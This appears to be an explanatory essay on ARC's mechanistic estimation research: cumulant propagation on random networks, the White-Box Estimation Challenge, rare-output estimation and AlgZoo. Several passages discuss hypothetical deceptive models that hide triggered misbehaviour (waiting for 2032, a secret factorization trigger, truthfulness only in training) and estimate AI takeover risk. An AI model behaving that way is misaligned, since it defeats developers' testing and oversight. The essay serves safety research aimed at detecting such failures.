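The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* measures compute by counting arithmetic operations. It reports that the new algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because the team did not seriously try to optimize them for hardware. Most of the running time goes to operations that make up only a small part of the count, and the researchers expect better code to fix this.

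### Rare outputs

To test the estimators on rare events, Wu and colleagues took networks with a width of 256 and four hidden layers, and replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. They compared third-order propagation with sampling based on 5,695 runs, which used a similar amount of computing.

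Sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller, about one in 570,000. It did better than every other method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

Estimates this far into the tail need very accurate cumulants. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 4.6 standard deviations with probability about two in a million. There, an error of 1% of a standard deviation in the mean changes the probability by about 5%. A skewness of only 0.02, which comes from the third cumulant, changes the probability by about a third.

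The result is encouraging because the estimator does not need any observed failures. But these rare events are in the ordinary tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution, unlike those in ARC's three-condition example, where a hidden trigger, one unusual kind of input, makes several unlikely things happen together. Random weights are very unlikely to contain such a trigger.

### Phase 1 of the contest

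In May 2026, the research center and the contest platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to compete with the method. Under the rules of AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, an entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. The grader multiplies the program's mean squared error by the fraction of the computing budget it used, or by a set minimum fraction if it used less. Lower scores are better.

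The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest that allowed any method, including sampling. The organizers wrote that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

After a warm-up with eight layers, AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set the width at 256 and the depth at 32. The budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations was enough for about 65,000 runs of the network. AIcrowd later confirmed that the best methods at this width and depth tended to be variations of sampling, and two entrants who tried both approaches also found that sampling did better.

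*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* reports a score of about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for an estimator based on cumulant propagation, about 2.5 times worse than the grader's plain sampling reference of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. The team's sampling-based entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, seven times better than the reference. A forum post titled *Phase 1 write-up* reports 1.77 × 10⁻⁶ for a cumulant method and 3.07 × 10⁻⁷ for the same entrant's sampling method.

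The strongest documented entries chose their sample inputs carefully. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output. The average output over Gaussian inputs is therefore the average output over unit-length inputs times a known constant, the average length of a Gaussian input. The entrant skibidi toilet (2026) used this in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* to reduce the problem to averaging over a sphere.

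Several teams then used a set of 66,048 directions that covers the sphere very evenly. It consists of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, with each axis used in both directions. Any two axes from different sets have a cosine of 1/16 or −1/16. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a construction of this kind and scored 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. Its squared error was 2.7 times smaller, and the rest of the gain came from using only 64% of the budget.

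jamesrahenry (2026) reports in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* that another entrant used the infinite-width correlation map to prove that these directions are nearly optimal. Averaged over very wide random networks, no other fixed set of the same size can do more than about 0.02% better without giving some directions negative weight. That average is the right one to use when choosing inputs before seeing the network. But the method still runs the network and assumes that untested directions resemble the tested ones, so it isn't mechanistic by ARC's working rule.

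The cumulant methods were less accurate on deeper networks because errors accumulate across layers. One entrant found that about 95% of the error at each layer came from the layer before. The same entrant calculated that an estimator given the true means and covariances at every layer would have placed only about fifth, because it would still treat the activations as Gaussian.

jamesrahenry also compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling across widths and depths. The depth at which sampling took the lead rose from below 24 layers at a width of 64 to at least 48 at a width of 1,024. At the Phase 1 shape the two were about equal. However, that comparison gave sampling only twice as many runs as the network's width, or 512 at this shape. With the contest's 65,000 runs, the squared error of sampling would be over 100 times smaller, while the analytic estimate would stay the same.

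These scores come from a public leaderboard, where the very top scores were unreliable. jamesrahenry reports that the two best scores disappeared when the organizers recalculated the board, after other entrants had argued that no legitimate method could explain them. The entry that then led had no published explanation either. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the organizers told marius_binner that they ran every entry on 50 public and 50 private networks. Some entrants had tuned their programs to the public ones.

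### Wider and shallower networks in Phase 2

For the second phase, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep so that cumulant methods would be more competitive, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). They also banned all computing outside the library that counts operations.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
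| Hidden layers | 32 | 16 |
| Depth over width | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Runs of the network that the budget pays for | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| Score of plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Score of a published cumulant entry | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ (Team Puffi) | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ (504aldo) |

The Phase 2 scores come from *Everything we tried*, a detailed account that 504aldo, an entrant ranked about tenth, published in September while the contest was still running. The estimator tracks third-order cumulants and part of the fourth order, and it scored about 200 times better than plain sampling. If structured sampling kept the sevenfold advantage over plain sampling that Team Puffi got from it in Phase 1, the cumulant method would still score about 30 times better than structured sampling.

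Under the infinite-width correlation map, a last-layer activation has a variance of about 0.07 across inputs after 16 layers. Dividing by 65,536 runs gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ for the sampling baseline, close to 504aldo's figure.

The change of shape accounts for most of the reversal. The budget allowed about as many runs as before, so sampling gained no accuracy. The ratio of depth to width fell eightfold, and if the squared error follows Wu and colleagues' conjectured (L/n)ᴷ, it should fall by a factor of about 500 at third order. The entrants' results are roughly consistent with this. Team Puffi's comparisons imply a squared error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for standard third-order propagation in Phase 1. 504aldo's first third-order entry in Phase 2 had an error of 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, about 270 times smaller.

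Entrants still had to improve the published algorithm, because the constants left out of the theorems are large. 504aldo calculates that the third-order version would have used 3.7 times the Phase 2 budget. That is as much compute as about 240,000 runs, whereas the table that ignores constants and depth would give about 1,000. 504aldo reduced the compute to a quarter of the budget by rearranging the calculation and compressing the contributions of early layers. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the code under 504aldo's direction.

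One of the improvements has no derivation. 504aldo approximates part of the fourth-order cumulants as a multiple of the covariances, using constants fitted on eight public networks. Without this approximation, the squared error roughly doubles. Another entrant tested the proportionality and found that it held almost perfectly in the first layer but had nearly vanished by the fifteenth. 504aldo replied that the two entrants had measured different quantities, and corrected the description of the method. The lower error still supports using the approximation for networks of this shape, but nobody knows why it works or where it would fail.

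The Alignment Research Center would prefer a method with a clearer explanation. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, it is less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code. A separate $20,000 prize in Phase 2 rewards the most useful algorithmic idea.

On September 10, the leading entries had slightly smaller errors than 504aldo's and used about 15% of the budget instead of 25%. 504aldo didn't know how those entries worked. Entries closed on October 17, and an entrant wrote on the AIcrowd forum that the winners would be announced on November 15. The organizers planned to rank teams by running each team's chosen entry on new networks. The public scores show that a cumulant method can beat plain sampling by a wide margin on networks of this shape, but without the final results we can't tell what kind of method won.

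### What the average over weights is worth for one network

Wu and colleagues' theorems bound the error only on average over random networks. With sampling, one can estimate the error for any particular network from the spread of its outputs, and reduce that error by drawing more inputs. Cumulant propagation is deterministic, so rerunning it on the same network reproduces any error.

The average squared error alone guarantees that at most one network in a hundred has an error at least ten times the typical size. The networks in the theorems allow a slightly better bound because their last layer is linear and its weights are independent of the estimator's earlier errors. Each output's error is therefore a sum of those earlier errors with random Gaussian weights. Once the earlier layers are fixed, this sum is Gaussian, and only its spread can vary between networks. An error this large then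 occurs for at most about one network in 300.

All the outputs of one network share this spread, so comparing many of them with sampling averages would show whether the network is one of the bad cases. But the comparison would be hardly more precise than sampling, and it would give little information about rare events.

The theorems also don't give the typical size. At a width of 256 or 1,024, we know it only from measurements on a limited number of random ReLU networks.

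Choosing a network by its performance also weakens the guarantee. Suppose someone draws 1,000 random networks and keeps the one that performs best on a task. The estimator's errors could be largest on the networks that perform well, so the bound has to cover all 1,000. To keep the chance of exceeding the bound at 1%, we would have to allow a squared error 100,000 times the average instead of 100 times. Gradient descent selects weights far more strongly than this, which would make any bound of this kind too loose to be useful.

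## Estimators tested on trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the high-order correlations it ignores are small and have random signs, so their effects mostly cancel. Gradient descent can make particular correlations large and align later weights with them so that their effects add up.

### What a low-order estimate leaves out

Suppose three neurons each output 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the first two are independent. Training might make the third neuron equal to the product of the other two. Any two of the three are then independent, so the covariances between them are zero. But all three output 1 on a quarter of inputs, compared with an eighth if all three were independent. If the third neuron is minus the product, the three never output 1 together.

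A second-order estimator uses only means and covariances, which are the same in each case. If a failure requires all three neurons to output 1, the estimator therefore gives the same failure probability for a network that fails on a quarter of inputs as for one that never fails.

Tracking third-order cumulants would fix this example, but not one with ten neurons in which the tenth is the product of the other nine. In that case, the connection doesn't appear in any joint cumulant of different neurons below the tenth order. A layer of 256 neurons has about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten, so an estimator can't check them all. According to the Alignment Research Center, specific high-order correlations can matter much more in a trained network, and its algorithm would need a list of which ones to track.

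### Rare outputs in small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested simpler estimators on three language models, with one, two and four layers. The models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and were trained on web text and code. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions with independent tokens, such as random Spanish tokens or random capital letters after the words "She screamed".

For each model and distribution, they picked 256 tokens that were the model's top choice with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method estimated these probabilities using at most 65,536 runs, in which plain sampling would usually find no occurrences. The true values came from the 4.3 billion runs described earlier. A token at the bottom of the range would be the top choice in only about four of those runs, so its "true" value is itself uncertain by about half.

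Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weights each input to correct for this. Suppose a model outputs "tree" only when three particular tokens appear in three particular positions, each with probability one in 1,000. The probability of "tree" is then 10⁻⁹. If we instead draw each of these tokens with probability 1/2, one input in eight produces "tree". Each token is now 500 times more likely, so we weight each of those inputs by 1/500³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying this weight by 1/8 gives the true probability of 10⁻⁹.

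The simpler version changes the probability of each token separately, using gradients to find the tokens that raise the target's score. It can miss interactions between tokens, for example if the score is high only when the last two tokens match. The other version takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time where the target's score is high. Wu and Hilton adapted the steps of this walk from a method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

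The main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. It records the last hidden layer's activations for each sample and splits them into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the output "tree" requires an unusual value of both parts, each with probability one in 10,000. About 6.6 samples have each unusual value, so about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations have both, giving an estimate of 10⁻⁸. A sorting step avoids going through the combinations one by one.

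The weak point is that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. In the three-neuron example, the third neuron is uncorrelated with each of the other two, but the two together determine its value.

Both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the Gaussian baseline described earlier. That baseline was barely better than always guessing the same well-chosen constant, which is how Wu and Hilton represented plain sampling. The simpler importance sampling method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. Results also varied a lot between distributions, and the simpler method did much better than the random walk on Spanish tokens.

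The scoring penalized underestimates more than overestimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, so an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with three constants, fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Someone estimating the probability of a real rare failure wouldn't have true values to calibrate with, so the scores are better evidence about which method is most informative than about how accurate it would be in use.

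*Low Probability Estimation*, a post by a former ARC researcher, calls this a negative result for ARC's methods. That seems fair for the method ARC tried, quadratic logit decomposition, but that method was a weak test of reading the weights. Hilton notes that it uses only the last hidden layer, and hopes that later methods will use the intermediate layers. The method also infers the distribution of each part of the decomposition from samples, so it isn't mechanistic by ARC's working rule.

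Importance sampling must fail in some cases. If a model computed SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, nobody could feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. But treating the hash as random immediately gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that output. The hypothetical model that waits for 2032 might pose the same problem.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks so small that one might understand them completely. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple algorithmic tasks. The best-studied ones are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each.

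For a list of two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. The researchers worked out how a network with two hidden neurons, a and b, can do this perfectly. Both start at zero, and after each number x the network sets

- new a = ReLU(b − a + x)
- new b = ReLU(a − b − x)

At the end, the network outputs "first" if a is larger than b and "second" if b is larger. For the list 3, 1, the neurons (a, b) become (3, 0) and then (0, 2), so the output is "second". For 1, 3, they become (1, 0) and then (2, 0), so the output is "first".

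The trained version has the same pattern of signs but slightly different weights. For some inputs, two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. The boundary between the two answers is therefore at a tiny angle to the line where the numbers are equal, and the network is wrong on inputs between the two. The geometry gives an error rate of 1/(2π × 2,048), or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match the accuracy of these few calculations.

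| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

ARC also tests whether an explanation is complete by adding up how surprising its ingredients are. For the smallest network, the researchers checked 14 facts about the signs and sizes of weights and 4 comparisons between coefficients, each worth one bit. They also found two near-equalities worth 11 bits each, bringing the total to 40 bits. They judge that training plausibly used about that many bits of selection to find the weights, so the explanation leaves little unaccounted for.

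That analysis goes through every region where the network acts as a linear function, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the network with 32 weights, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. They think they more or less understand this network, but are less sure.

With 432 weights, going through the regions is no longer feasible, so they looked for meaningful quantities in the hidden neurons. One neuron holds approximately the largest number so far, not counting the latest (or zero, if all of them are negative). Combinations of other neurons give the maximum with one particular number left out. These are useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. In the list 5, 9, 7, for example, leaving out the 9 gives 7, while leaving out either of the others gives 9.

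Using this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that has 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate. But they had explained only 5 of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons, and most of the other 11 have denser connections. They also had no way to account for the errors in their approximations. They could therefore explain a good deal about how the trained network works, but couldn't use this to produce a competitive estimate of its accuracy.

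The center has challenged others to build an estimator that matches sampling on this network with the same computing budget. Ten thousand runs give the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Since one estimate could be close by luck, the suggested test adds random noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered networks. The researchers say that success on this network, or on most of the larger ones, would be a major breakthrough.

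A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims to have solved the problem, reporting an accuracy of 0.953019 "from the weights" and the same figure from sampling. The code is private, so outsiders can't check the claim. The exact match is also a reason for doubt, because two independent figures would reliably agree to six decimal places only with well over a hundred billion sampled runs. If both figures came from the same sample, the match would show only that the method had correctly sorted the network's known errors into categories.

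### Training on an estimate

An estimator can also replace sampled inputs during training. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the estimated loss, which tests whether the estimate stays useful as the weights stop being random.

Wu and colleagues describe an early example, *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022). It trained small networks on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, using summary statistics of the images in each class. It mainly used means and covariances, which amounts to treating the activations as Gaussian. Such a second-order estimate can evidently be good enough for training, but estimating rare failures is much harder, because the estimate is the same for any two sets of images with the same means and covariances.

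*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) also propagates covariances, in networks with skip connections. It calculates the covariance of each pair of neurons exactly, assuming the inputs to the nonlinear function are Gaussian. Wu and colleagues show that this extra precision hardly matters in wide random networks. It could matter more after training. For ReLU, keeping only the first term of the covariance formula misses 2% of the covariance when two neurons have a correlation of 1/16, but 24% when the correlation is 0.9. Even the exact calculation would miss the three-neuron connection, because it tracks only means and covariances.

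Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a student network to imitate a random teacher. Both had four hidden layers, of width 16 in the teacher and 8 in the student. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than one trained on sampled inputs with similar computation per step. They suggest this may be because their guarantees cover random networks, not partly trained ones.

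The small widths may also have hurt. Under their conjecture, the error grows with the ratio of depth to width, which is 1/2 for the student and 1/64 for a network of the same depth and width 256. The experiment shows that training on an estimate is possible, but the teacher had random weights and the inputs were Gaussian noise, so the student didn't have to learn a useful task.

The strongest result for this kind of training comes from Gabriel Wu, who ran the transformer tests with Hilton. The thesis *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) trains small recurrent networks to maximize accuracy on an algorithmic task. Ordinary gradient descent can't directly maximize accuracy measured on a finite sample, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes any answer, so the gradient is zero. Developers usually minimize a smoother loss, cross-entropy,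 instead. An estimate of accuracy over the whole input distribution does change smoothly with the weights, and Wu found that training on it often gave better results than training on cross-entropy.

### Plans for larger trained networks

ARC's most developed extension is to a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. With enough hidden neurons, training these weights can make the network approximate almost any function of its inputs. Suppose training produces x₁² − 1, where x₁ is one of the Gaussian inputs. This function has mean 0 and variance 2, and it exceeds 5 on 1.4% of inputs. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would exceed 5 only 0.02% of the time, so an estimator that stopped at the second order would underestimate this probability by a factor of 70.

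In *Competing with sampling*, ARC proposes to approximate the output by a polynomial and supply its coefficients as advice. The coefficients of a quadratic function form a matrix A. Once we subtract the mean, the function's variance is 2 × tr(A²) and its third cumulant is 8 × tr(A³), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For x₁² − 1, the matrix has a single nonzero entry of 1, so the variance is 2 and the third cumulant is 8. Polynomials of higher degree have many more coefficients, and each cumulant becomes an infinite sum of products of them.

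At the end of 2025, ARC believed that a program could learn the coefficients alongside the network. If the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, the program also had enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. ARC was still looking for a faster method for layers that were large but not that wide. This progress was partial and theoretical, and ARC hadn't yet tested whether the algorithm would be faster than sampling in practice. ARC left training both layers, or more than two, for later work.

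For deeper networks, Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part, which training has selected, plus a random part. The estimator would follow the structured part closely and handle the random part as it does a random network. The structured part could take relatively few numbers to describe. A matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries, but if training had added only the product of one column of numbers and one row of numbers, 20,000 numbers would describe the addition.

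Yang and colleagues measured an effective rank below 10 for each training update, which gives some reason for hope. But the sum of many thousands of such updates could have a much higher rank. The part left over might also contain structure that looks random to a simple test, as the tenth neuron did in the earlier example.

The estimator would need new advice as the network changes. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a proof by induction, where the results for random networks are the base case and the inductive step would be a rule for updating the advice after each gradient step. No such rule exists yet. One version of the plan would describe the weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but the researchers don't think this works quite as stated. For example, a network could begin by scrambling its weights with a function that is hard to invert, and the useful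 structure might then be in the scrambled result instead of the weights.

### Inputs known only from examples

Nearly all of these tests use inputs drawn from a known probability distribution. Developers have only a sample of what users write, and a rare failure may depend on combinations that the sample doesn't contain.

*Low Probability Estimation* gives the example of a model whose explanation shows that it behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always appear together, it is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. Even a perfect explanation of the model wouldn't reveal which is closer to the truth, because the correlation depends on the prompts people write.

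According to the post, ARC's answer is that an estimate only needs to reflect what the model has learned about such correlations. The post's author finds this reasonable as a defense against a model that plans to misbehave, since its plan would depend on what it knows. But it wouldn't help much with accidental failures, because the model has no reason to know how often they occur. The author also spent a year at ARC trying to define "what the model knows", without success.

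*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the staff member's account, describes a more concrete approach that extends the earlier example of a Gaussian with an unknown mean to more flexible forms, such as an image or text generator that turns Gaussian noise into realistic inputs. The estimator would again use examples to fill in the details. The Alignment Research Center says its researchers have spent very little time on this approach, though they now see it as a series of definite technical questions.

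A generator is itself a trained network, so the estimator would have to analyze it too. For rare failures, the result would also depend on how well the generator reproduced unusual inputs, which have the fewest examples to check against.

The input distribution doesn't always have to be realistic. Developers could choose one broad enough to include the dangerous inputs, then train the model until its estimated failure probability on that distribution is low. Hilton suggests this for the hypothetical model that waits for 2032. Testers can't write convincing news from 2032, but they could fill in the president's name and other details at random, so that some combinations would convince the model. The estimator might then detect the danger without finding any of those combinations.

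This could fail if the trigger were too improbable. *Low Probability Estimation* discusses Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it receives the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. Any distribution written in advance would give the right factors an extremely low probability, so the estimated danger would be too small to affect training. Hilton replies to a similar case that one could define a distribution indirectly, such as "all inputs that satisfy this equation", without being able to produce any of those inputs. This would still require someone to think of the right equation.

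The problem of unknown inputs doesn't arise in games, because their rules define every position. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that a good explanation of two chess programs should make it possible to predict how often one beats the other from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. Christiano expects such an explanation to be as hard to find as one for a language model.

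### How likely the approach is to succeed

Christiano, who helped introduce heuristic estimators in 2022, returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the organization about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI that is broadly better than humans makes its work obsolete. Those goals include automatically and efficiently finding explanations of models trained on real-world data, and using those explanations to answer questions that sampling can't.

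The plan depends on two claims. The first, which extends an idea of Gowers to all computations, is that a surprising result always has an explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so a process like gradient descent could find both. Christiano puts this at less than even odds. The history of mathematics offers some support, but this evidence may be biased, because mathematicians tend to work on problems they have some hope of understanding, and gradient descent doesn't select for that.

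Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would lower the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. The argument for doing it anyway is that more conventional safety methods could all fail together. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that they break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's plan the most promising single backup.

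The former ARC researcher puts the chance of the full plan working at about zero. One reason is the gap between current results and the questions a useful estimator would have to answer. *Low Probability Estimation* gives the example of prompting ChatGPT with ten random English words and estimating how likely it is to write at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". A reply could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that the author sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the web, the answer depends on what it finds.

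Christiano has since replied to some of the former researcher's objections. One objection was that an explanation has to treat some facts as given, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and that ARC had no principled way to choose them. If "the model behaves well when asked to" could be taken as given, the explanation would be useless for safety. Christiano answers that only facts about outside data should count as given, and that the simplest set of such facts should be preferred. Everything the network computes from them would need an explanation. This makes the goal clearer but more demanding, because ARC can no longer treat a hard-to-explain computation as a fact about the world.

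Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubts that a complete account of a model's computation would show whether the model is aligned with what people want, because the same action can be helpful or harmful depending on what someone meant and on facts outside the model. This objection applies less to estimating how often a model does something that a precise test can detect. But someone still has to write that test, and the staff member says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

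Christiano says in the same discussion that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. If the approach is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

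## How these guarantees differ from explanations of internal mechanisms

ARC's standard for an explanation is unusual because it requires a "full, algorithmic understanding" of a network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have identified many features and algorithms in models far larger than those in AlgZoo, but they write for human readers, and their accounts usually cover only part of a network. ARC calls this "partial, human understanding". The statistical theory in the sections on random weights and training has a different aim from both.

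| | Statistical theory | Mechanistic interpretability | ARC's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Typical sizes, correlations and losses, often across many networks | Particular features and algorithms in one network | All the structure that training put into one network |
| Who must understand it | Theorists | Anyone who wants to know how the network works | An algorithm, and possibly no person |
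| What counts as success | Predictions match measurements on average | A person can predict or change what the network does | Estimates are at least as accurate as sampling with the same computing |

ARC expects that an explanation could be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano applies this to a chess program that sometimes stops trying to win. The estimator would give a lower probability of winning in those games, but it would never output a statement that the program isn't trying. No one could learn the rules of chess from it either. It might still help to find positions where the program plays badly, by identifying the assumptions behind its good play and then breaking them.

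### Physics, biology and one particular network

Simon and colleagues compare the theory of training to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They write that interpretability is still "largely a qualitative science", partly because meaningful functions are hard to define mathematically. Nobody can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. A theory of training would be quantitative but too low-level to determine what anything inside a network means.

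They expect the two fields to help each other. Theorists could check assumptions that interpretability researchers often make, such as that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, or that each feature matters on only a small fraction of inputs. Interpretability researchers would give theorists phenomena to explain.

The comparison fits what the two fields now produce. The rules of μP apply whatever a network has learned, much as the laws of heat apply to every animal. The comparison is less helpful for thinking about guarantees, because biologists can get probabilities from mechanisms. A child who inherits the sickle-cell variant of a gene from both parents has sickle-cell anemia. If one in ten copies of the gene in a population is this variant, and parents pair up at random, about 1% of children will have the disease. That figure combines a mechanism, a measured frequency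 and an assumption of independence.

ARC's estimates have the same form. They are as quantitative as physics, but they concern the details of one network, so they don't fit clearly on either side of the comparison. ARC also has an advantage over people who study organisms, because researchers can measure every weight and activation in a network. As Simon and colleagues point out, this means that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because parts of them are hidden.

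### A failure that needs 20 bits

A small example shows what each approach contributes. Suppose that a network's input includes 20 independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One hidden neuron computes

ReLU(b₁ + b₂ + … + b₂₀ − 19),

and the network fails whenever this neuron is above zero. That happens only when all 20 bits are 1, so the failure probability is 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

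Statistics of the weights barely reflect how likely this failure is. Changing the bias from −19 to −20 would make the failure impossible, while changing it to −18 would make the failure 21 times as likely, because 19 ones would then be enough to cause it. In a network with a million weights, either change would move the average weight by only one millionth.

Activation statistics aren't much better at detecting the failure. There is a 99% chance that the neuron stays at zero in all 10,000 random runs. Its measured mean, variance and correlations would then be zero, so it would appear to do nothing. Its true correlation with each bit is about 0.001, which takes millions of runs to detect, and the failure itself would probably have appeared by then.

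One could instead approximate the sum of the neuron's input bits with a Gaussian that has the same mean, 10, and the same variance, 5. This Gaussian exceeds 19.5 with probability one in 93,000, which is only 11 times too high. But the true probability can be much higher for other inputs with the same means and covariances. Twenty fair bits can be independent in every pair and still all equal 1 with probability as high as one in 22. To derive this limit, let S be the number of ones. The product (S − 9)(S − 10) is never negative for a whole number S, averages 5 whenever the pairs are independent, and equals 110 when S is 20. So S can be 20 at most 5/110 of the time, and some distributions reach that limit.

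Someone who finds the neuron and reads its weights learns the exact trigger, so they can immediately write down a failing input and repair the network by lowering the bias. This may be more useful to a developer than any probability. But calculating the probability of failure also requires knowing how often each bit is 1, how the bits depend on one another, and whether the network can fail in any other way. If a second neuron caused a failure when 17 other bits were all 1, the total probability would be nine times as high, and someone who had studied only the first neuron would have no way to know this.

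An estimator of the kind ARC wants would take the mechanism as advice and multiply the 20 probabilities, assuming the bits were independent until someone pointed out a connection. If the frequency of 1s in each bit were unknown, 10,000 sampled inputs would be enough to estimate each frequency to within about 1% and the product to within about 4.5%. Counting failures directly would take about 500 million runs to reach the same accuracy. The advice would also have to include the second neuron, which is why ARC insists on complete explanations.

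### When the inputs change

The same network can be nearly safe or very unsafe, depending on what it receives.

| Distribution of the 20 bits | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Fair and independent | One in 1,048,576 |
| Each is 1 with probability 0.6, independent | About one in 27,000 |
| Each is 1 with probability 0.9, independent | 12% |
| Fair, but independent only in pairs | Up to one in 22 |
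| Fair, but always equal to one another | One in 2 |

A failure rate measured in the first row gives no information about the rates in the other rows. Anyone who knows the mechanism can calculate the rate in each row from the distribution of the bits, without running the network again.

The strongest argument for studying mechanisms is that it could help us predict failures on inputs unlike the training data. Christiano argues that if we understand why a model's predictions are accurate in training, we can predict when they will get worse elsewhere. For example, a model might tell the truth only when it believes it is in training. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that this was one of the original reasons for interpretability research, since models can behave in new and harmful ways outside their training data. testingthewaters therefore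 asks researchers to pay attention to the data on which they test their explanations.

The argument does depend on the explanation remaining correct on the new inputs. The explanation of the 20-bit network remains correct because it follows from the weights, but interpretability researchers usually have weaker evidence for their explanations.

### The new evidence about single neurons

For years, many researchers considered neurons too confusing to study individually. Anthropic (2023) wrote that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs, such as one in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

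Several studies from 2026 challenge this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have gradually broadened what they detect. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job.

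A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports experiments on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in these experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons still had several unrelated roles.

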